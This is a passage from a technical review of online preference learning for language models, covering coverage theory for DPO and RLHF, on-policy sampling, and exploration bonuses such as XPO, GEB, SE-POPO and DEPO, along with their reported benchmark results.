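Song and colleagues proved that offline DPO needs coverage everywhere (global coverage), while RLHF needs it only near the reference (local coverage). They illustrate the difference with three possible answers. In their example, the reference gives y₁ and y₂ half of the time each and never gives y₃. The true rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both zero, so the best policy is the reference itself. With β = 0.1, DPO learns an implicit reward of −0.01 for both answers. These errors are tiny, and because they are equal, they have no effect on the DPO loss. But the policy gives y₁ and y₂ with probability 0.5 · e^(−0.1), or about 0.45 each, and the remaining 10 per cent or so goes to y₃. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is therefore infinite, because the reference never gives y₃. A real language model gives every text some probability, so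 the divergence would be finite, but y₃ could still be gibberish.

RLHF avoids this as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. The policy that maximises its objective multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. If the scores lie between −R′ and R′, this policy can gain at most 2R′ in reward over the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues show that the shortfall from the best policy is then at most of order C·√e, where e is the reward's mean squared error on the reference's answers. C is the global coverage coefficient for DPO and the local one, which is never larger, for RLHF.

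The local coefficient can still be enormous. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. A policy within that limit can give an answer half the time even if the reference gives it 10¹⁷ times less often. The guarantee is useful only if the reference covers nearby policies reasonably well, which Song and colleagues have to assume.

In this theorem, the fresh samples bring no new human judgements, and one of their uses is to measure the KL divergence. Song and colleagues tested this use with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to a fixed dataset but also samples unlabelled answers from the current policy and uses them to penalise drift. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 44.4 per cent with DPO to 50.5 per cent, while the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval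 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7 per cent with HyPO, 28.4 per cent with DPO and 26.0 per cent without either. Fresh answers can therefore help without new labels, although PPO still did better on the summaries.

Data can also be informative about answers it does not contain. In another example from Song and colleagues, two features describe each of three answers: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The policy scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and all three answers start with a probability of one third. Suppose the comparisons favour the second answer over the first, and training moves one unit of weight from the first feature to the second. The probabilities become 9, 24 and 67 per cent. Both compared answers have become less likely, and the policy now favours the third, which nobody judged. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of these features,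 the third answer is the best. In such a model, the data must cover the features but need not include every answer.

### How each round makes the next more informative

In an online loop, coverage changes as the policy changes, whereas Song and colleagues treat it as a fixed property of the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses this change for DPO trained in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates n pairs of responses, a labeller compares the two responses in each pair, and training minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone.

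Let r be the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the best policy for the penalised objective. The coverage coefficient C(r) compares how much answers vary in their features. It is the largest factor by which the best policy's answers vary more, in any direction, than those of a policy up to r away. With high probability, one round gives

(new distance)² ≤ A · C(r) / n,

where A collects constants and logarithmic terms. Coverage improves as the distance shrinks, so the same number of comparisons then brings the next policy closer still.

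In general, C(r) is at most e^(2r). Suppose C(r) equals that limit, the starting distance is 3, and each batch has 400·A comparisons. The last column shows what the same formula gives if all the comparisons so far come from the reference policy.

| Round | Coverage coefficient of the fresh samples | Distance after the round, fresh samples | Distance, reference samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
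| 2 | 7.5 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

The two methods perform equally after the first round because both have sampled only from the reference. With fresh samples, the second batch comes from a better policy and is far more useful. By the fourth round, progress with fresh samples has almost stopped, because each policy is trained on a single batch and a batch of this size cannot bring the distance much below 0.05. In the general theorem, the error likewise shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that falls as 1/√n.

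The proof depends on strong assumptions. Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model and come from an accurate labeller, since otherwise training converges to the labeller's preferences instead. The policy must be a linear softmax, so training changes only the weights on fixed features, as when developers freeze a network and train its last layer. The best policy must belong to this class, and its answers must vary in every feature direction. Each batch must contain at least roughly C comparisons, where C is the coverage coefficient at the start. With fewer, the first step may not improve coverage. In the worst case, C is exponentially large and ordinary sampling takes too long to find good answers.

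### Counting the comparisons

The same analysis proves that any offline method, which learns only from pairs written by the reference policy, needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to come within a distance ε of the best policy. The worst case is a reference that gives some answers so rarely that most comparisons contain no information about them. On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε), where R is the largest possible starting distance.

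At ε = 0.01, with R = 1 and constants dropped, offline training needs 10,000·C comparisons. For on-policy training, the coverage term is about 4.6·C, but a second term is 10,000 regardless of coverage, which limits the saving when C is small.

| Coverage coefficient C | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 46,000 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 4.6 million |

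Greater precision still requires more data when the samples are fresh, but poor coverage no longer multiplies the amount needed. The table shows growth rates, not realistic sample sizes. The constant in the on-policy theorem is above 2,800 even before accounting for the number of features.

Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion for noisy reward scores instead of comparisons. In their model, a task has nested steps, and the reward for each step becomes visible only after the policy has solved the earlier ones. Suppose that one random continuation in eight solves each step. Finding an answer that solves five steps takes about 33,000 samples from a fixed reference policy. A policy that learns each step before moving to the next needs about eight samples per step, plus repeats to average out the noise. They prove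 that sampling only from the reference policy can slow the decline in error to a logarithmic rate, while on-policy sampling concentrates on the promising region. This advantage depends on graded rewards, because a policy rewarded only for complete solutions would get no signal from partial progress.

### When to buy labels, and a two-round sampler

The coverage improvement theory also suggests how to divide a labelling budget between rounds. To shrink the distance by a fixed factor, a batch must grow in proportion to C(r)/r². With C(r) = e^(2r), this ratio is 45 at a distance of 3, 7 at a distance of 1 and 122 at a distance of 0.1. The first and last rounds therefore need the most labels, because coverage is poor at the start and the remaining error is small at the end. If coverage improves quickly enough, the batches in between can shrink and add little to the total number of comparisons.

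The researchers also designed a sampler that removes the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and answers, computed before training to reveal as much as possible about every feature. If answers differed in only one feature, this distribution would draw from the two extremes, because comparing them shows the feature's effect most clearly. The first round gives a rough estimate that holds for all answers, so the resulting policy covers the best answer well. A second round refines the estimate. The total is of order d·R²/ε², where d is the number of features.

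This is a modest form of deliberate exploration, with the unusual answers chosen in advance. But for a language model, it would require optimising over all possible answers to every prompt. The language-model experiments tested the ordinary loop instead.

### What the experiments compared

In the summarisation experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on-policy for five rounds on its own summaries, labelled by a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The offline model trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Over five repetitions of each, the on-policy model's win rate rose far above the offline model's, which levelled off early and fell after the first epoch.

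The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and general chat prompts.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two rounds | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.4% |

The gains shrank each round, from 7.9 to 3.3 to 2.3 points, which is consistent with the policy approaching a limit, but three rounds are too few to measure a rate. On two of the six other benchmarks, TruthfulQA and a science test, offline DPO stayed more than a point ahead.

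Neither experiment tests the bounds directly. The theory compares fresh samples with equally many new pairs from the reference policy. In the experiments, the on-policy models were trained on new labelled pairs in every round, while the offline models were trained on the same pairs again. The results therefore show that new pairs are better than repeated ones, but not how much of the gain comes from better coverage.

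### When training makes the best answer rarer

Sampling from the current policy does not always improve coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. REINFORCE changes an answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability and to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average, so a common good answer can gain faster than a rare excellent one.

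Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 10 per cent of the time, a good one (0.9) 70 per cent and a useless one (0) 20 per cent. After one exact gradient step of size 1, the probabilities are 9.7, 74.1 and 16.2 per cent. The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the excellent answer becomes slightly less likely.

Huang and colleagues prove that training can make the best answers exponentially unlikely while the average reward keeps rising. In their construction, the starting model gives a best answer at least about one time in six. After that probability collapses, training stalls for exponentially many steps. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot be the cause. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy takes effect only after the probability has fallen.

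Their remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy at intervals, with a strong penalty between resets, so that training proceeds by small, reliable steps. In preference training, however, repeated resets weaken the overall penalty. If each round solves the penalised objective exactly and then resets the reference, K rounds multiply the original probabilities by e^(K·r/β), as if β had been divided by K. *Coverage Improvement* reports that REBEL, a method with such resets, reached 43.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 in its third round and fell to 42.9 per cent by its fifth. A variant that corrected for the compounding was still improving slightly in its fifth round, at 44.1 per cent. The differences are small, but resets suit a trusted reward better than a faulty one.

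The collapse theorem covers policy gradients, not DPO. The coverage improvement theory avoids the problem by assuming each round fully minimises the loss, but a fully online loop takes only one gradient step per batch.

### Finding the best answer, or matching the whole distribution

Greedy training uses the current reward estimate without adding a bonus for uncertain answers. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show why this can work when training includes a KL penalty with weight β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives no answer more than e^(1/β) times as often as the reference does, so the reference must sometimes give every answer that the best policy gives. They prove that the total shortfall in the penalised objective over T rounds grows only as log T. But the bound also includes the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β =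 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In their simulations, with six possible answers and β = 1, greedy training was about as fast as methods with exploration bonuses but had a slightly higher total shortfall.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) obtains much faster rates with a less demanding criterion, which is whether the learned reward ranks the right answer first. Under this criterion, the total shortfall of greedy online training stays below a fixed limit however long training runs, and offline training needs only on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons to bring the expected shortfall below ε.

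This is consistent with the offline lower bound of C/ε², because the two results measure different things. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time. After 101 labels, the chance that the majority favours B is below 1 in 40,000, but the estimate of the 73 per cent still has a standard error of about 4 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 2,000 labels, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 200,000. The sign of the reward difference is enough to choose the winner, but the best penalised policy also depends on the size of the difference, and a small β magnifies any error. At β = 0.1, misjudging a reward difference by 0.1 changes the odds between two answers by a factor of 2.7.

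Kang's proof requires the best answer to beat all others by at least a fixed margin in every reward function the learner considers. This is hard to believe for texts that differ by a word or two, although Kang argues that people could not reliably notice smaller differences anyway. For the tests, Kang chose a problem with a clear margin. In a simulation with six answers, the online learner almost always ranked the best one first well before round 100. Offline, an exponential curve fitted the decline in error better than an inverse one, with an R² of 0.875 against 0.656.

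By this criterion, fresh samples give no better rate than a fixed dataset, but poor coverage can still affect the constants. If the reference model rarely gives the best answer, few comparisons include it, and the exponential decline is slow. The criterion is also better suited to a reward model that picks from a list of candidates than to a chatbot, whose users receive samples from the whole distribution. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up on models that adapt to individual users, Kang (2026) finds that the fast rates hold only if users' tastes are diverse enough.

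### The shuffled pairs as a test

Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data, which contained every pair from an online run in random order, are hard to explain under both theories. Each theory assumes a learner that fits its comparisons exactly, so their order should not matter. The shuffled data included the late pairs, which are the most informative according to the coverage improvement theory, yet offline training on it gained little except on Chat Arena, the only dataset where the result fits the prediction well.

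Bounds that count informative labels also cannot explain the online run's advantage, because its labels gave it no new information about the gold preferences.

Song and colleagues' account fits somewhat better, because shuffled pairs no longer come from the current policy and so cannot show where it is drifting. But online training also did better at equal KL divergence, so control of drift is not a full explanation. Good coverage of the best policy does not guarantee success either. The offline model learned little from pairs written entirely by the final online policy, perhaps because that policy's answers had become too uniform, which would violate the assumption that they vary in every feature direction.

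The remaining candidate explanation is the path of training. Training a neural network takes a limited number of gradient steps, and the effect of training on a pair depends on what the network would write at that moment. Huang and colleagues' theory makes the path central and emphasises small steps from the current policy. That emphasis is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that offline pairs helped most when at least one answer came from near the starting policy. No comparable theorem yet covers DPO or IPO on a neural network.

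## Exploration bonuses, and when ordinary sampling is not enough

The guarantees for fresh samples in the previous section depend on a starting model that occasionally gives good answers. If it almost never does, an online loop can run for a very long time without producing one useful comparison. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a small example and proposes adding an exploration bonus, an extra term in the DPO loss, to address it.

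### A good answer that never turns up

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0.5, so people prefer A 62 per cent of the time. The reference policy gives A with probability e^(−1/(8β)), which is about 1 in 268,000 when β = 0.01. The best policy's odds of giving A rather than B are e^(0.5/β) times the reference policy's, so it gives A almost every time.

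In each round, online DPO samples two answers from the current policy, adds the labelled pair to its data and refits the policy to all the pairs so far. At first, both samples are B. When the two answers in a pair are identical, h is zero for every policy, so the loss is always log 2 and the gradient is zero. The policy therefore stays at the reference, and the next round is no more likely to produce A than the last. Xie and colleagues show that, with probability at least roughly 37 per cent, this continues for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, during which the policy's penalised objective stays at least 1/8 below the optimum.

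| β | Reference's probability of A | Rounds in which online DPO may learn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |

At β = 0.01, the actual shortfall is about 0.375, because the reference scores 0.5 and the best policy scores 0.875 after the KL penalty is subtracted.

On-policy sampling cannot help here. Fresh samples become more informative as the policy improves, but the policy stays identical to the reference until A appears. Larger batches would reduce the number of rounds needed but not the total number of samples. This is consistent with the proof of rapid convergence in the previous section, which requires at least roughly C comparisons per batch, where C is about 268,000 in this example.

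The example makes A rarer as β falls, so the theorem does not mean that lowering β with a fixed reference slows online DPO. A small β matters because it allows the best policy to frequently give an answer that the reference almost never gives.

### Optimism from one extra term

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, where the learner acts as if the rewards were as high as the data allow. It then either earns a high reward or gets a lower one and corrects its estimate. Doing this directly would mean searching through all the reward functions that fit the comparisons, which is impractical for a language model.

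Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) avoids the search by using the formula behind DPO. For the best policy, every answer y satisfies

β log Z = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

and β log Z is also the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach. Suppose the policy gives a familiar answer half as often as the reference does. With β = 0.1, that policy implies an attainable value 0.069 above the familiar answer's reward. The less often it gives the familiar answer, the more it implies that something better exists elsewhere. A learner can therefore be optimistic simply by making the reference's usual answers less likely, as far as the comparisons allow.

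XPO draws one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference. It then minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ(βh),

where both sums run over all pairs so far and α sets the strength of the bonus. With α = 0, this is nearly the same as online DPO.

In the two-answer example, pairs of B with B still add only a constant to the DPO part, but the new term is lower for a policy that gives B less often. If the only candidates are the reference and the best policy, XPO switches to the best policy after the first round, and the next pair is A and B. If A had been worse than B, labels on these pairs would have moved the policy back.

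The extra term deliberately causes a kind of likelihood displacement, because it makes familiar answers less likely without specifying which answers should become more likely. In offline training, nobody would judge the answers that became more likely, but in an online loop the policy soon writes some of them and a labeller compares them.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO needs on the order of C_cov/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the optimum, ignoring factors for the reward range and the number of candidate policies. C_cov, the coverability coefficient, measures how well the best sampling distribution covers the candidate policies, whereas ordinary coverage depends on the reference. In the example, a distribution that gives each answer half the time covers every policy to within a factor of 2, so C_cov is at most 2. The bound has no factor that grows exponentially in 1/β.

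The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a model that can represent the best policy. It also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss, although the extra term makes the loss non-convex and probably harder to minimise as β shrinks. For long texts, C_cov could in principle be as large as the number of possible texts, so the guarantee is useful only if the candidate policies have a lot in common.

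### XPO against plain DPO

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. A preference model of the same size labelled two answers per prompt. The baseline was DPO in the same loop without the bonus. They also tested a published DPO model that had learned from the best and worst of eight answers per prompt.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | ArenaHard | GSM8K |
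|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, two answers per prompt | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, two answers per prompt | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO, eight answers per prompt | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO gained about 2 points over DPO on the chat benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be chance. Drawing eight answers without any bonus required four times as much generation, but scored higher than XPO on two of the three tests.

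The bonus was also very weak. Its weight α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. With β = 0.1, the formula above shows that DPO initially pushes on the log probability of each answer with a weight of 0.05, which is 5,000 times the bonus's first-round weight. The gap h would have to reach about 92 before the two weights were equal.

The set-up differed from the theory in other ways too. The failure theorem applies only when β is below about 0.087. In the experiments, both answers came from the current policy, although Xie and colleagues say this can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference has good coverage. The results are evidence about a slightly modified DPO loss, but not much evidence about the failure case that motivated it.

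### VPO, SELM and the missing constant

Two other groups published similar bonuses shortly before XPO. Cen, Mei and colleagues called theirs value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), and Zhang, Yu and colleagues called theirs self-exploring language models (SELM). The common idea is to fit the comparisons while favouring reward functions with a high attainable value, β log Z.

This does not work if taken literally, because adding a constant to every reward raises the predicted value without changing the fit to the data or the best policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025) formalise this criticism in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. If the reward is written as β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO, then β log Z is always zero, because the policy's probabilities add up to one. Under the usual KL penalty, the bonus therefore cancels out, and training leads to the same policies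 with or without it.

Under some other penalties, the bonus is harmful. With the forward KL divergence, for example, it becomes −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is highest when the policy equals the reference. The bonus then works against exploration by pulling the policy back towards answers that the reference already favours.

The working versions of all three methods avoid the cancellation by tying the rewards to a fixed point.

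| Method | What fixes the constant | Quantity the bonus lowers |
|---|---|---|
| SELM | It measures rewards relative to the reference's answers | log π(y) on the reference's answers |
| XPO | It ties the attainable value to the rewards of the reference's answers | log π(y) on the reference's answers |
| VPO | It sets the average reward of a chosen set of answers to zero | log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) on that set |

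In VPO, setting the average reward of the chosen set to zero makes the promised value equal to −β times the average log ratio, by the same formula that XPO uses. Since π_ref is fixed, the log ratio has the same gradient as log π(y), so in training the methods differ mainly in which answers they make less likely.

According to Li and colleagues, VPO and SELM in practice apply the bonus to rejected answers. The bonus therefore roughly adds to DPO's push against those answers but, unlike that push, does not fade as h grows. The theoretical guarantees differ more. Xie and colleagues note that VPO's guarantee covers only linear models and depends exponentially on the KL parameter, and that SELM has no bound on the number of comparisons needed.

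### A more general bonus

Li and colleagues propose that, to be optimistic, a bonus should favour an answer more strongly the less often earlier policies gave it. In practice, they use the reference in place of the earlier policies. Under the KL penalty, a bonus meets this condition if it averages a decreasing function of π(y) over the reference's answers. Their general exploratory bonus (GEB) has three versions, which use −π(y), 1/π(y) and artanh(1 − π(y)).

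As implemented, SELM, XPO and VPO are special cases of GEB, so the criticism applies more to their derivations than to their code. The condition also treats answers that a language model rarely writes as uncertain, but most of them are rare because they are bad.

Li and colleagues compared the bonuses by training two models for three rounds, using labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, on held-out prompts from the same source and with the usual KL penalty.

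| Training | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

None of the three earlier bonuses, SELM, XPO and VPO, clearly beat plain DPO on both models. Their differences from DPO were no larger than about 1.5 points, and Li and colleagues did not repeat those runs. They did repeat the DPO and GEB runs five times. GEB's average lead was 2 to 3 points on Mistral and 1 to 1.7 on Llama, with standard deviations of about 1 point, and five of the six comparisons were statistically significant.

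GEB also had a tuning advantage, because the researchers tried several bonus weights and reported the best, while plain DPO has no such weight. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge and a correction for length, the three versions of GEB scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9, against 25.7 for DPO.

The policies trained with GEB wrote more answers to which the reference model assigned low probability. GPT-4 rated those answers about as coherent as DPO's, which suggests that the bonus did not make the policies write gibberish. But the range of words and phrases hardly changed. For instance, the share of distinct word pairs was between 26.9 and 27.4 per cent with GEB and 27.0 per cent with DPO.

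The gains were larger on difficult mathematics. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000. An automatic checker marked the answers, and each pair contained one right and one wrong solution. The scores below are the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
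|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| GEB, three versions | 92.8 to 93.0 | 64.6 to 65.8 | 28.2 to 29.5 |

This test is much closer to the failure case, because the right answers are rare and the labels are reliable. The gain on OlympiadBench was 7 to 8 points. However, the measure favours varied attempts, so the gain does not establish that a single attempt became more likely to succeed. The test did not include a comparison with the other bonuses, or with DPO given more samples per problem.

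### When the opponent is too weak

XPO's guarantee still contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this factor to lopsided comparisons. Suppose a poor answer has a reward of 0, a good one 5 and an excellent one 6. Under Bradley–Terry, the good answer beats the poor one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the excellent answer beats it 99.8 per cent of the time. It would take about 2,000 comparisons of each with the poor answer to separate those win rates by two standard errors. If the good and excellent answers are compared directly, the excellent one wins 73 per cent of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough to tell them apart by the same standard.

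In XPO's theory, one answer in every pair comes from the reference, so as the policy improves, this opponent becomes too weak for the comparisons to provide much information. Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, instead replaces the opponent at intervals. It first trains a policy against the reference, then uses that policy as the next opponent, and repeats this about R times. Even against a weak opponent, each interval can improve the reward by a constant amount. Once the opponent's reward is within about one point of the policy's, differences in win rate translate into differences in reward without an exponential factor.

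For SE-POPO, the bound on the number of comparisons needed grows as R⁷/ε², where R is the reward range. For XPO, the bound on the shortfall after T comparisons is proportional to e^(2R)/√T, so the number needed grows at least as e^(4R). Doubling R from 5 to 10 multiplies SE-POPO's bound by 128 and XPO's by about 485 million. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that XPO needs that many comparisons. SE-POPO's main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features and requires a β that shrinks as training gets longer.

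SE-POPO's bonus is the policy's estimated chance of beating the opponent, where XPO uses the attainable reward. Computing it exactly requires new samples during each update, which was too slow. The practical version therefore maximises

σ(−β log(π(y′) / π_ref(y′)))

on the opponent's answers y′. Like XPO's bonus, it makes those answers less likely, but it can never exceed 1, so its push eventually fades.

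Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-SFT over three rounds. A fixed reward model labelled the pairs and judged the first two tests below. Both answers came from the current policy in every run, so the experiment did not test the slowly changing opponent.

| Result after three rounds | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
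| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO gained 4 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but only about 1 point in the tests with the training reward model. Its answers were 4 per cent longer than DPO's, and the researchers acknowledge that it exploits length slightly. They expect this because the loss reduces the log ratio of y′, which encourages longer answers. The AlpacaEval score corrects for length, so length is unlikely to explain all 4 points.

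A bigger concern is that the researchers tuned the bonus weights for SE-POPO and XPO on AlpacaEval, trying five starting values, and then reported AlpacaEval as a benchmark. The largest gain is therefore on the test used to select the settings. No method was consistently best on nine academic benchmarks. SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

A separate experiment with plain DPO supports the argument about weak opponents. After three rounds, the win rate against the initial model was 91.2 per cent when both answers came from the latest policy, and 89.4 per cent when one came from the initial model.

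### A bonus based on past comparisons

XPO, VPO, SELM and GEB do not keep track of which kinds of answer labellers have already compared. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a method, DEPO, that does. It averages the model's internal states over each answer and compresses the result to 512 numbers. The difference between the two answers' vectors, ψ, represents the pair. A matrix V accumulates the directions of past pairs, starting from a multiple of the identity matrix, and the uncertainty about a new pair is

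b = γ · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where γ is a scaling factor.

If V starts as the identity and all past pairs have vectors of length 1 pointing in one direction, the uncertainty in that direction falls from γ before any comparisons to 0.1γ after 99, while the uncertainty in any perpendicular direction stays at γ. b can therefore distinguish an answer that is merely rare from one that differs from everything compared so far, which the reference's probability cannot do.

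In theory, DEPO adds b to the estimated reward difference when it calculates the chance of beating the opponent, so the policy can raise its bonus by generating uncertain answers. The practical version, like SE-POPO's, avoids sampling during the update. It computes the bonus only on answers the policy has already generated, so b is a constant inside the sigmoid for each pair. The bonus's gradient scales with the sigmoid's slope, which is 0.25 at 0 and 0.105 at 2. If an answer's probability has not changed, greater uncertainty therefore makes the bonus larger but its gradient smaller. The published formula also makes the opponent's answer more likely, whereas SE-POPO's makes it less likely. It is therefore unclear whether any gains come from the uncertainty estimate.

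The theoretical improvement is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues give a worst-case bound in which regret grows as d√T, where d is the number of features, and a second bound of √(dT/γ₀) for data that vary by at least γ₀ in every direction. But they assume that no pair's vector is longer than 1. The variation over all d directions then adds up to at most 1, so γ₀ cannot exceed 1/d and the second bound is never smaller than d√T. Any improvement is therefore limited to logarithmic factors. Both bounds also grow exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

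Zhang and colleagues tested DEPO with the same prompts and reward model as the SE-POPO paper and a similar Llama 3 starting model. After three rounds, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1 for DPO, 38.2 for XPO and 40.1 for SE-POPO. On prompts like those in training, DEPO's win rate was 74.1 per cent and DPO's was 72.5 per cent, with reported variation of about half a point. The results for the three baselines are within 0.2 points of those Chen and colleagues published, so they add little independent evidence about XPO or SE-POPO.

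DEPO's gains, including its lead of 1.6 points on training-like prompts, depend on the weight of the bonus. At a tenth of the best weight, its win rate on these prompts was 72.2 per cent, and at twice the best weight it was 72.4 per cent, both about the same as DPO's. On AlpacaEval prompts, both settings did worse than DPO. The paper gives no answer lengths, so length could also have contributed to the win rates, though less to the length-controlled score.

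Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write programs. In each pair of programs, they treated the one that passed more tests as preferred. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| SE-POPO's bonus | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
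| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO beat DPO by more than 4 points on easy and medium problems but by only 1 point on hard ones, where good answers are rarest and exploration should matter most. The untrained model did better on hard problems than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not reflect how hard the problems are for this model.

### When a bonus is likely to pay

An exploration bonus is most useful when the reference model rarely gives a good answer. Developers can check this before training by sampling repeatedly from the model and having a reliable judge look for good answers, much as Li and colleagues did when they filtered their mathematics problems. If a good answer usually appears among eight or sixteen samples, drawing more samples per prompt is simpler than adding a bonus. Otherwise, ordinary sampling may provide no useful comparisons, and a bonus can help, but only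 if it moves the policy towards good answers and not just away from familiar ones.

The KL penalty must also be weak enough for a rare answer to matter. In the two-answer example, suppose the reference still gives A once in 268,000 times but β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies A's odds by e⁵, or about 148, so it gives A about once in 1,800 times. A policy that never finds A therefore loses almost nothing. At β = 0.01, the best policy gives A almost every time, so missing A loses most of the possible gain.

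Finally, the labels must be reliable for unfamiliar answers. All the chat experiments above used a fixed preference or reward model, whose errors tend to be largest on the answers that a bonus favours. An optimistic policy may then find an overrated answer instead of a good one, and a win rate computed with the same reward model would still rise. Mathematics checkers and program tests reduce this risk, and the largest gains outside AlpacaEval came from experiments that used them. In chat, the gains over DPO on training-like prompts were mostly between 1 and 3 points, so small that the choice of bonus weight could account for much of the difference.

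## Choosing which comparisons to label by the model's uncertainty

Exploration bonuses change the loss so that the policy produces unfamiliar answers. Developers can instead leave the loss alone and learn more from each label by choosing which answers to compare. They sample many answers from the current policy and request a label for the pair that would give the reward model the most information. This method cannot help if the policy never produces a good answer, because developers choose only from answers it already produces.

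### How an ensemble shows uncertainty

If a reward model gives answer A a 50 per cent chance of beating answer B, people may be evenly split, or the model may have been trained on too few similar comparisons to predict which answer they prefer. A label is much more useful in the second case, but a single prediction does not distinguish the two.

An ensemble can estimate the model's uncertainty. It adds many small scoring networks, or heads, to one language model. The heads start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons. Their predictions converge where the data determine the outcome and continue to differ elsewhere.

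Suppose three heads score two pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry model turns each head's reward difference into a chance that the first answer wins.

| | Reward difference, by head | Chance that the first answer wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 52%, 50%, 48% | 50% | 0.0004 |
| Pair 2 | 2, 0, −1 | 88%, 50%, 27% | 55% | 0.064 |

The averages are similar, but the variance is about 150 times as large for pair 2. All three heads give each response in pair 1 about an even chance of being preferred, so its label would be close to random. Pair 2 is the better one to label because its label would be evidence for some heads and against others.

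The useful measure of uncertainty is the variance in the heads' predicted probabilities, not in their rewards. If three heads estimate the reward difference between two answers as 5, 7 and 9, their estimates vary widely, but each implies a probability above 99 per cent that the first answer is preferred. A label would almost certainly confirm that prediction.

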